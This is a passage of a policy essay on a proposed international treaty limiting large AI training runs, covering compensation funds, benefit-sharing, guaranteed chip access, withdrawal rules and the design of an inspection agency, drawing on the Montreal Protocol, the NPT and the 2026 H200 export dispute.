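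*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Google spent $191 million on computing power to train its Gemini Ultra model. By strict incremental accounting, a state that cancelled a run like that would save that money. It would lose whatever the model would have earned or done for its army, which nobody knows before training the model. Unlike a converted refrigerator factory, which still makes refrigerators, a state that gives up its most ambitious AI project has nothing equivalent to put in its place, and its government could claim almost any sum as compensation.

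Paying for value instead of cost has gone badly before. Under the Kyoto Protocol, chemical factories, mostly in China and India, could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas they produced. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories seem to have produced extra HFC-23 so they could be paid to destroy it. If a treaty paid for forgone AI capability, a government could likewise announce an enormous training programme and then demand payment for cancelling it.

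The Multilateral Fund guards against this by refusing to pay for converting CFC equipment that a factory installed after 25 July 1995, so nobody could profit by building a CFC factory after that date. An AI fund could refuse to pay for monitoring any data centre that a state began after the treaty talks opened. That would be hard on a poor country planning its first data centre, which might need an exception up to some modest size.

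### How far a Montreal-sized budget would go

The Multilateral Fund's largest budget was $965 million over three years, or about $322 million a year. That would buy about 10,300 H100s a year at the Scher draft's price, and the 2027–2029 budget would buy about 7,400 a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, most of it in data centres and the equipment inside them, so $322 million equals about seven hours of their investment. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that a single training run will need as much as $1 billion of computing power by 2027, slightly more than the Fund's largest three-year budget.

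The same money would achieve much more if it paid for monitoring instead of chips. The Multilateral Fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, an average of $1.9 million each. That would buy 61 AI chips, or it could pay for a small national office for several years, with enough staff to keep a register of chips, read the monitoring data and accompany inspectors. A fund of Montreal's size could therefore help dozens of poor states comply, but it would barely increase their computing power.

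### Ways of sharing the benefits

States may want more than repayment of their expenses. Benefit-sharing means giving other states money, computing power, model access or training so that they gain from AI. Dennis and colleagues group the options by what the richer side provides.

| What members share | Examples | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, cloud computing, data, technical training | Recipients build dangerous models or enter the race |
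| Access to finished models | Subsidised use, lower prices in poor countries, downloadable models | Misuse, and dependence on a foreign supplier |
| Money | Company profits, tax revenue, dividends from shares in AI firms | Donors fail to pay, or recipient governments misuse it |

The first option comes closest to giving away what the treaty restricts. Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI races in which sharing technology narrows the gap and tempts a trailing state to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out. Cloud computing is safer to share than chips because the provider can reduce or withdraw it. The weakness of training people is that they may leave the country. By one count, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India in 2022 stayed there.

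Models carry less risk when users reach them through the developer's servers, where the developer can enforce rules. The developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. But cost is a barrier for the poor. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month came to at least 20 percent of average income in low-income countries. A subsidy would remove that barrier only for people with an internet connection, and just 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

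Money is the most flexible incentive, because a government can spend it on clinics or power lines if it needs those more than AI. But it also depends most on donors' generosity, and only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with digital infrastructure and narrow AI tools for uses such as health care and farming, which would do some good at little risk.

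They also raise an objection that applies to a chip treaty. Powerful states could put new controls on a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax them in return for a deal that mainly preserves their own lead. An outsider that lost its chip supply in January and was offered aid in June would probably see the offer that way. The fund would look less like a bribe if it existed before the restrictions began and if recipients helped to run it, as developing countries do in the Multilateral Fund.

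### What governments have offered so far

Nobody has yet offered money for complying with AI limits. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) find in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI governance still lacks systematic mechanisms for spreading AI's benefits, and the existing offers are small or uncertain.

The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in September 2024 to help countries that lack computing power, data and skills. Secretary-General António Guterres later took up the idea, and in February 2026 he was still asking for contributions toward a $3 billion target, about three times the largest budget of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. But contributions would be voluntary, whereas the Montreal parties accepted fixed shares. Recipients would not have to limit training or admit inspectors, so the fund would not give poor states a reason to sign a treaty, though it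 could help one indirectly by giving them some AI capacity to protect.

China's offer is more definite. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Dividing the 1,000 training places a year equally among the 28 countries that founded the AI organisation with China would give each about 36, enough to staff a regulator but too few for an industry. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for training and wider access to AI in developing countries.

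### Whom a fund can persuade

In the earlier formula, a state gains by joining if (*q* − *s*)*A* + *F* > *C* + *P*. A fund that meets exactly the cost of complying makes *F* equal to *C*, and both drop out. What remains is

(*q* − *s*)*A* > *P*

A poor state without a large AI programme has a *P* close to zero. If its costs are paid, it gains by joining as long as it thinks the probability that members will deliver is higher than *s*, the share of the benefits it could get from outside. Covering costs could therefore determine whether many African, Asian and Latin American governments join. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss benefit-sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier. Their membership is worth having because some of them could serve as smuggling routes or host hidden data centres.

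Paying a state's compliance cost doesn't remove *P* if the state has a programme to protect. In the first row of the earlier table, a state with *q* at 0.5, *s* at 0.3 and *A* at 100 stayed out because access was worth only 20. Paying its compliance cost of 10 raises the left-hand side of the full formula to 30, equal to the cost of joining, so the state would be indifferent. China's *P* is surely far larger in proportion. The Gulf states have sovereign wealth funds worth trillions of dollars, so a grant of a few million would make little difference to them. They want chips and a say in the rules. India falls somewhere between, because it could use the money but has turned down treaties over the rank they gave it.

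If drafters copied the Montreal test, which sets a limit per head, China could easily become a recipient rather than a payer. Suppose China has a million H100-equivalents for 1.4 billion people, and a Gulf state has 100,000 for ten million. China would then have about 700 per million people and the Gulf state 10,000, so the Gulf state would have to pay. Eligibility for an AI fund should depend on national income and total computing power instead.

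China has received more money under the Montreal Protocol than any other country, and the United States has proposed reclassifying it as a developed country, which would end its eligibility. Congress would be very unlikely to pay for monitoring Chinese data centres, and China can afford to pay for it itself. The UN's scale of assessments for 2025–2027 sets China's share at about 20 percent and the American share at 22 percent. If every member of an AI treaty paid into a $322 million annual budget on that scale, China would owe about $64 million and the United States about $71 million.

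China could pay that sum quite easily. Accepting the label of a developed country would be harder, since China insists that it is a developing one and leads an organisation that claims to speak for the others. But in September 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, said that China would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization talks, while keeping its developing-country status. Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol similarly encourages developing countries to contribute but does not require it, so a country can pay and still be classed as developing.

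China would benefit from contributing, because a government that helps to finance other countries' compliance is hard to portray as the treaty's target. Smaller states would also have less reason to see the arrangement as American. Article 10 lets members count some direct aid towards their contributions, provided that it is additional, covers agreed costs and relates strictly to compliance. Under the same rule, China could count training places for inspectors and chip regulators, but not for app developers.

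### What a fund does to enforcement

Expelling a state that breaks the rules ends the inspections there, so members will hesitate to do it. Withholding the next payment is a milder penalty and therefore, by Barrett's reasoning about punishments, a more credible one. Russia's experience under the Montreal Protocol supports this. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. It did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so help came through the World Bank and the Global Environment Facility, a separate environmental fund. The parties tied that aid to Russia's cooperation over its plans and data, and the donors paid in stages. Russia objected, but it supplied more information and closed its last CFC factories at the end of 2000, almost five years late. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but a treaty meant to stop a dangerous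 training run would have to work much faster.

The penalty also fails if the donors stop paying first. Contributions to multilateral development organisations fell by 15 percent in 2024, from $107.6 billion to $91.3 billion, according to the OECD. An AI fund could guard against such a fall by taking a small charge on data-centre investment instead of asking parliaments for money every three years. A charge of 0.1 percent on the $400 billion that the four American companies invested in 2025 would have raised $400 million. The companies would lobby against the charge, but the fund would have to collect it from only a few of them.

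Drafters should be careful with the clause that makes developing countries' duties depend on the funding. It protects poor states if the promised money doesn't arrive, and without a similar clause in an AI treaty, they would have to trust rich states to pay. But copying the clause whole would be dangerous. If a state complained of late payment and the members could not act until their next annual meeting, a thousand H100s could complete about thirty training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the meantime. A safer version would excuse an unpaid state from buying monitoring equipment as long as it switched off the chips the equipment was meant to monitor. The ban on large training runs would apply whether or not the money had arrived.

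Payment in chips would be the riskiest form of support. A year's budget could buy 10,300 H100s, and if they all went to one well-run cluster, it could reach the prohibited limit in about 27 hours. If they were spread among fifty countries, each would have about 200 and would need roughly two months to reach the limit, but inspectors would have fifty more places to visit. Cloud computing avoids most of these problems because the provider can cut off access within minutes. A government that already suspects containment may prefer to own its chips for the same reason.

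## Guaranteeing members access to permitted AI

A fund can pay for cameras and inspectors, but a government that fears containment will also want assurance that it can keep buying chips and AI services once it has accepted the limits. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 tried to give a similar assurance by recognising a right to peaceful nuclear technology for states that renounce nuclear weapons. Its members still disagree about how much technology the right covers.

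### The nuclear bargain

Five articles contain most of the bargain:

- Article I applies to the five recognised nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons for now, but may not give them to anyone or help states without them to make them.
- Under Article II, every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Under Article III, those members accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Exporters may sell them nuclear material and specialised equipment only if safeguards apply. The checks must not hamper a member's economic or technological development.
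- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, as long as they comply with Articles I and II. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

States without nuclear weapons renounced them in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament that many of these states believe has not been kept.

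The biggest dispute over Article IV concerns enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that most reactors burn. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for a typical power station and to around 90 percent for a bomb. The same machines can enrich uranium for either purpose, and reaching reactor grade takes well over half the work needed for a bomb.

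Iran and many developing countries argue that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers uranium enrichment, because the treaty bans weapons but no civil technology. Brazil, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have all enriched uranium as members without nuclear weapons. American governments have usually replied that the text mentions no right to enrich and protects only peaceful activity, so a state that hides its plants from inspectors can't rely on it. The wording allows both readings. But it doesn't oblige anyone to sell enrichment plants, and the main exporters, who coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, rarely do.

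In 2015 Iran accepted a deal with six powers that capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent for fifteen years, without settling whether it had a right to enrich. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. The peace group WILPF (2026) blames that withdrawal for Iran's later enrichment, which went as high as 60 percent. A state considering an AI treaty would have good reason to remember that Iran accepted limits and inspectors, then lost much of the benefit when one government withdrew.

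The NPT's review conference of April and May 2026 did not settle the question. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites. The disputed line only repeated what Article II already requires and didn't mention enrichment, though the American delegate did accuse Iran of enriching uranium to "levels with no civilian purpose", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). For the third time in a row, the conference adopted no final document. The last conference to adopt one, in 2010, called for respect for each country's fuel-cycle policies,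 wording that each side can interpret in its own favor.

An AI treaty would invite the same argument if it promised access to "peaceful AI" without defining it. It would do better to list what members may buy and state any limits as numbers.

### A reserve against cut-off

A state may want its own uranium enrichment plant because it doubts that foreigners will keep selling it fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to India's Tarapur power station for thirty years, but it stopped after Congress passed a stricter export law in 1978. In the 1970s Iran bought a 10 percent share in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but never received any fuel from it.

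The IAEA's answer is a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2019 with about $150 million from the United States, the European Union, several other governments and a private foundation. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. A state can buy the fuel at the market price if its normal supply fails in exceptional circumstances and it can't find another seller. The state must have full safeguards, and the IAEA must have found no diversion of nuclear material, but the state does not have to give up enrichment.

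The fixed conditions are the most useful part of the design, because they make it hard for a supplier with a political grievance to block a sale. No state drew on the bank in its first five years, which might mean the market was working well but is little evidence of whether the bank discouraged anyone from enriching uranium. Iran continued enriching, and a bank of this size can't reassure a country that plans twenty reactors.

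An AI reserve could hold computing time in working data centres rather than a stockpile of chips, because chips are out of date within a few years, while uranium keeps for decades. The data centres could be spread over several countries so that no single government could close the reserve. At the Scher draft's price of $31,250 a chip, $150 million would buy 4,800 H100s, not counting buildings and electricity. That might keep a small country's hospitals and tax offices running through a dispute with its supplier, but it would be too little to matter to China.

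### Whether civil help spreads weapons

Access to a permitted technology can also help a state develop a forbidden one. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. According to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, the test strengthened the case for firm control over the flow of nuclear material.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann used more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 to examine whether India was typical. Countries that received civil help were several times as likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. He found this link even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. But very few countries start a weapons programme in any year, so a large relative increase can still be a small absolute one. If the yearly chance were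 1 in 1,000, for example, a fivefold increase would raise it to 1 in 200.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and handling spent fuel, was substantially linked to states' decisions to pursue weapons after 1972. This is awkward for the NPT because the IAEA both runs the aid programme and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

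Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and colleagues challenged Fuhrmann in a 2010 exchange in the journal *International Security*. A serious problem is that a government already considering a bomb has a reason to seek civil agreements, so the ambition may come before the aid. In his own research, Kroenig blamed a narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs, weapons-grade material and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

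Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, although the programmes did give them more technical skill. He offered two explanations. A power programme attracts attention, so other states are more likely to notice secret weapons work. It also makes sanctions more painful, because a country with reactors has more to lose if its suppliers leave.

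Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. A cooperation agreement may bring a country training and a small research reactor without making it very dependent on anyone, whereas a fleet of power stations needs foreign fuel and parts for decades. For AI, this suggests that members should be most careful with help that is closely related to the forbidden activity, and should favour help that the recipient needs them to keep providing.

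However, suppliers have much less time to react when a country diverts a data centre than when it diverts reactor fuel, because the country only has to run a different program, rather than extract plutonium and build a bomb.

### A ladder of access

Members could offer four levels of access, each giving the recipient more independence than the one before.

| Level | What the member gains | How easily it turns to forbidden training | Whether suppliers can take it back |
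|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use of models | AI services without buying hardware | With difficulty | Within minutes |
| Model weights | Private use and freedom to adapt the model | Fairly easily, given some chips | Never |
| Monitored chips | Its own data centres | Easily, if inspectors leave | Slowly, as the chips age |
| Chip-making equipment | Its own supply of chips | Very easily, through chips that nobody has counted | Hardly at all |

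With hosted use, the model stays in the supplier's data centre and the member sends it requests over the internet. A hospital could analyse scans this way without owning any AI chips. The main danger is distillation, in which a state trains its own model on the hosted model's outputs, but it would still need its own chips to do this. Hosted use also requires the member to send its data abroad, which few governments would accept for military records.

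A member that has a model's weights can keep its data in the country and adapt the model to its own language or laws. But sixteen unmonitored H100s could use up the Scher draft's allowance of 10²³ FLOP for further training in about ten weeks, and no inspector would see if the owner kept training. Members could reasonably begin with models that anyone can already download, since withholding those protects nobody.

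Monitored chips would let a member run any permitted model and carry out small training runs. Suppliers could stop selling it more chips, but the effect would take years because it would keep the ones it had. If a member buys 10,000 chips a year and each lasts five years, it will eventually have 50,000. If deliveries then stop, it will still have 40,000 after one year and 20,000 after three. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, think that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that arrived before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

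Chip-making equipment would give a member real independence. Suppliers would keep some influence, because lithography machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, but a machine can stay in use for decades. A worried member could instead buy a share in a factory abroad, with a right to part of its output, which would be cheaper. Iran's experience with Eurodif shows that such a share is worth little if the host government won't release the goods.

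A suspicious government will have the least trust in the levels of access that suppliers can withdraw most easily. For a hosted service, the trust term *q* in the earlier formula can fall to zero overnight, whereas a chip in the recipient's own building has already been delivered. The members therefore can't make access both completely safe for themselves and completely reliable for the recipient. They could limit the problem by opening hosted use on the day a state joins and selling it chips as soon as inspectors can monitor them.

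### What the published draft offers

The book website's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which closely resembles the Scher draft, writes part of this ladder into treaty terms. Article VI gives a "presumption of approval" to sales of AI chips between members, but not to sales of chip-making equipment, because a factory can outlast its owner's membership. Ordinary advanced chips and the machines that make them could move freely between members.

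These rules are a sensible safeguard, but they guarantee little, because a presumption only sets out what officials should normally decide and gives a buyer no enforceable right. The preamble refers to preserving access to AI's benefits, but no article creates a right like the one in Article IV of the NPT.

Although the draft favors members, it would still let non-members rent monitored chips in member states over the internet. The notes at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest that members could ban this too, along with remote use of AI models. Allowing remote access makes joining slightly less attractive, since outsiders would already have the lowest level of access. But it also gives members a strong reply to the charge of containment, because outsiders' hospitals and businesses could keep using AI. Members should probably allow remote access and make chip ownership the reward for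 joining.

A guarantee that a government could rely on might read as follows:

> Any member in good standing may buy hosted AI services, permitted models and monitored chips on ordinary commercial terms, up to its published share of each year's production. Suppliers shall not refuse or delay a sale because of a trade dispute, a political disagreement or the buyer's technical progress. They may stop supply only if inspectors report a breach or a refused inspection, or if the buyer gives notice of withdrawal. If a supplier stops for any other reason, the other suppliers shall make up the shortfall within 60 days.

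Without a published share, a supplier could honour the clause by selling ten chips. The clause's last sentence deals with the Tarapur problem, in which a single legislature cancelled a promise its government had made. That remedy would work only for goods with more than one seller. Samsung and Intel could perhaps replace some of TSMC's production, at considerable cost, but nobody could replace ASML.

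Members should also promise not to attack declared data centres that pass inspection. A state that registers its chips with an international agency gives its rivals a list of targets, and the attacks on safeguarded sites in Iran will make governments wary of registering. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several military crises.

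### The H200 as a test of credibility

The recent history of Nvidia's H200 chip suggests how China responds to access offered without a guarantee. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the chip, then one generation old, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. American officials would consider each application on its merits instead of normally refusing it. China's total purchases of a product could not exceed half of its sales to American users. Sellers had to certify that exports would not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment.

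A separate presidential proclamation on 14 January imposed the 25 percent charge, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The charge is an import duty, which Washington can collect because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and they pass through the United States for testing on the way to China.

Beijing then held back its own companies. In May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that nobody had completed a sale and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, according to an opinion column in The Washington Times. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities, which might total fewer than 200,000 chips, if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A week later, an American official still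 described the number delivered as very small, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

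On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt may have resulted from Beijing's own restrictions.

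Reports give three reasons for China's reluctance: it wants to protect its domestic chip industry, it fears that American chips could be a cybersecurity risk, and it does not want to depend on American technology. But its companies were plainly keen to buy. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing let some chips in for training but wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running models. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China pursued self-sufficiency.

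A treaty guarantee could reduce the fear of dependence, but it would not help a Chinese chipmaker that doesn't want to compete with Nvidia. The reports don't show whether fear of dependence or industrial policy mattered more. If it was industrial policy, even a fully trusted offer would meet resistance.

The American offer also gave Beijing good reasons for distrust. The January rule cites a need to maintain American "technological superiority". In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Congressman John Moolenaar proposed allowing exports only while the United States had at least ten times as much AI computing power as China. Phillips-Robins and Tan prefer a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, and would let China buy only chips about as good as the ones it can make itself. Either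 plan would be very close to containment, because China's access would depend on its staying far behind, whatever it did about safety.

Washington had asked for no limits on Chinese AI in return and had made no lasting promise, so the H200 case is only weak evidence about a treaty in which both sides accept limits. It does suggest fairly strongly that permission to buy American chips won't persuade Beijing to rely on them if either government can withdraw that permission at any time.

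### Leverage, and what a guarantee does to it

Members can punish a violator by cutting off its access, and this threat becomes stronger as the violator's economy comes to depend on that access. A guarantee limits what members can use the threat for. Under the clause above, the United States could not withhold chips to win a dispute over tariffs or soybeans.

Cutting off chips only for breaches of the AI limits would reduce the suppliers' bargaining power, but it should make the threat of a cut-off better at enforcing the treaty. If suppliers stop chips for many other reasons, a state that complies with the limits may still lose its supply, so it has less reason to comply. The Dutch and South Korean governments would also find it easier to justify to their own companies a cut-off that followed a reported breach than one that followed an American trade dispute.

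The guarantee slows the response to a suspected breach, because suppliers must wait for inspectors to report one. The delay matters little for hosted services, since the supplier can watch for misuse and act within minutes of the report. But even an immediate halt to chip deliveries leaves the suspected member with the chips it already has, which is a reason to deliver chips monthly rather than yearly.

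### Leaving after benefiting

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, having already expelled the inspectors, it ended the suspension and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. The other members have never agreed on North Korea's legal status under the treaty.

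North Korea is an imperfect example of a state that stocks up on foreign help and then leaves a treaty. It largely built its own plutonium-producing reactor, and it never got the power stations that the Soviet Union promised when North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. But it had earlier received Soviet training and a research reactor, and a 1994 deal with Washington brought it fuel oil for several years. The NPT did not require it to return anything. American nuclear cooperation agreements, by contrast, generally let the United States demand its equipment back if the buyer tests a bomb or ends its safeguards, and the UN Security Council encouraged other exporters to adopt similar terms in 2009. But a right to demand equipment back is of little use against a government that has closed its borders to inspectors.

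The website's draft treaty is much stricter. A departing state must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, as in the Scher draft, but it must also surrender or disable its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, members may still sabotage or attack any project there that aims at superintelligence.

The draft's weakness is that it sets no date within the year by which a departing member must give up its chips. A member with 10,000 chips that intended to cheat could give notice of withdrawal, expel the inspectors and reach the training limit in little more than a day, before the council had met. Chip deliveries should therefore stop on the day notice arrives, and the state's clusters should be shut down that day with inspectors present. Its hosted services could continue until it left.

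The duty to surrender equipment on leaving would also make some states reluctant to join. It covers everything above the size limit, including chips a member owned before it signed and factories it built without help. China could have to give up Huawei's production lines if it left, so a government unsure of the treaty would find it safer not to join. A milder rule would reclaim only what the state had acquired as a member, leaving a departing China with roughly the equipment it had before joining. China's negotiators might accept that rule, but the drafters of a ban on superintelligence probably would not.

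Compensation would soften the stricter rule. If a chip cost $31,250 and had a useful life of five years, a state that returned it after two years could receive three-fifths of the price, or $18,750. Payment would give a government leaving the treaty over an unrelated dispute a reason to return its chips, though it would do little to persuade one that wanted to train a dangerous model.

Members can also limit how much there is to reclaim. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station and takes the spent fuel back, so Iran does not keep the plutonium in it. Similarly, once a buyer had reached its agreed total of chips, suppliers could deliver a new chip only when the buyer returned an old one. The draft treaty already counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until its agency certifies their destruction, so inspectors would have the records to run such an exchange.

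## Choosing who administers the restrictions

Under the guarantee clause, suppliers may stop selling to a member once inspectors report a breach. A buyer will therefore want to know who employs the inspectors and who can overrule them. The treaty's administering body is the organisation that applies the criteria, verifies compliance and decides whom to restrict. Proposals often give all of this to one agency, but it is really five jobs:

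1. Setting the criteria means writing the limits, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and revising them as the technology changes.
2. Verifying means counting chips, reading sensors and visiting data centres.
3. Licensing trade means approving or refusing each shipment.
4. Finding a breach means deciding whether the evidence shows that a state broke a rule.
5. Deciding the response means choosing between a warning, a halt in deliveries, sanctions and anything harsher.

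Several organisations share these jobs for nuclear technology. The NPT and each state's agreement with the IAEA set the criteria, and IAEA inspectors verify compliance. National governments license exports. The IAEA's Board of Governors finds states in breach, and the UN Security Council or individual governments decide how to respond.

Neutrality matters most in verifying compliance and deciding whether there has been a breach, because suppliers have to believe the result before they give up sales. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was still pursuing nuclear weapons. A month later the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived programme, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The IAEA was right, but the United States invaded anyway. The inspectors' reports did make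 it easier for France and Germany to refuse to take part.

Governments will keep issuing export licences, since these rest on national law and national customs officers enforce them. They can still promise to follow the agency's findings. They will also make the final decision on harsh responses, which reduce their own trade and could lead to war. Setting the criteria needs expert advice more than neutrality, because the governments bound by a limit will insist on voting on it.

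### Seats and votes in three existing bodies

| Body | Seats | Votes needed for most decisions |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35, of which 13 go to technically advanced states | A simple majority of those voting |
| Executive council of the chemical weapons organisation | 41, divided among regions | 28 of 41 |
| Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee | 14, half for developing countries | 10 of 14, with at least four from each half |

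The IAEA Board designates 13 of its members, and the General Conference, which includes every member state, elects the other 22, according to NTI's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2024). The IAEA Statute reserves the designated seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any region not represented among the ten. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. An AI treaty that copied this formula would in practice give the United States and China permanent seats without naming them, but either could be outvoted.

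The formula for the elected seats is outdated. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seventy years of argument over the Board's membership, which last grew in 1973. In 1999 the General Conference approved an increase from 35 seats to 43, but two-thirds of all member states must accept the change, and the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* lists it as not yet in force. Twelve member states can't sit on the Board because they belong to none of its regional groups. AI rankings change much faster than nuclear ones, so a treaty should recalculate its reserved seats every few years from the chip registers that members already have to file.

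The chemical weapons organisation's council needs two-thirds of all its members to approve decisions of substance, but a surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it. Any member state can demand one in another's territory. Under the test-ban treaty, the council would have to approve an inspection first, so an accused state could block one much more easily. Yet no member state demanded a surprise inspection in the chemical convention's first quarter-century, probably because an accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed and could expect a search in return. An AI treaty should therefore let the agency's own staff start a surprise inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

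The Multilateral Fund's committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the countries that pay into the fund. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group. When all fourteen members vote, a proposal needs at least ten votes, including at least four from each group. Any four members of the same group can therefore block it, as can any five members of the whole committee. The committee has nearly always decided by consensus, probably in part because decisions are easy to block.

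An AI treaty could put chip exporters in one group and importers in the other. China would not fit neatly into either group, since it buys advanced chips, makes its own and may soon export them. The double majority also suits spending decisions better than findings of breach. Delaying a grant for a refrigerator factory does little harm, but four allies of an accused state could block a finding against it indefinitely.

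### Staff and secrets

Outsiders will also ask whether the inspectors really work for the agency. The IAEA Statute forbids staff to seek or accept instructions from anyone outside the agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. Such a promise can be hard to keep. In the 1990s a UN commission searched Iraq for forbidden weapons, using many experts on loan from governments. In 1999 American officials admitted that their intelligence services had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the admission proved it partly right. The commission's successor hired its inspectors as UN employees.

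Governments can also remove a director they dislike. In April 2002 the members of the chemical weapons organisation dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, at American urging, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said he was removed for trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he didn't get the job back.

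An AI agency would have trouble finding neutral experts, because few people understand large training clusters and most of them have worked for one of the companies they would inspect. Huawei would be unlikely to welcome a former Nvidia engineer who might return to Nvidia the following year. The agency could send mixed teams and bar inspectors from working for a competitor of an inspected company for perhaps three years after the inspection, but it would have to pay them very well during that time.

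Inspectors also need tips, because a satellite or an intercepted message may reveal a hidden data centre that they would never find by visiting declared ones. Under its Statute, IAEA members decide for themselves what information to pass on. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes information from other states and organisations as a very small part of what the IAEA has, and says that staff validate it and compare it with other evidence. But Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, complains that almost all of the IAEA Board's findings of non-compliance have been based on such information. Both could be right, because a single tip can start a case that years of routine reports would not.

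The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that the IAEA's credibility would suffer badly if it did not rigorously vet the intelligence it was given. Under the safest rule for AI, inspectors could use a tip to decide where to go, but never as proof of a breach. A guilty state would sometimes escape because inspectors arrived too late to find anything. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that it believed was a secret reactor. The IAEA received the American intelligence on it only in April 2008, after Syria had cleared the site, and the Board did not find Syria in breach until June 2011.

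### An agency of allies and an agency under two powers

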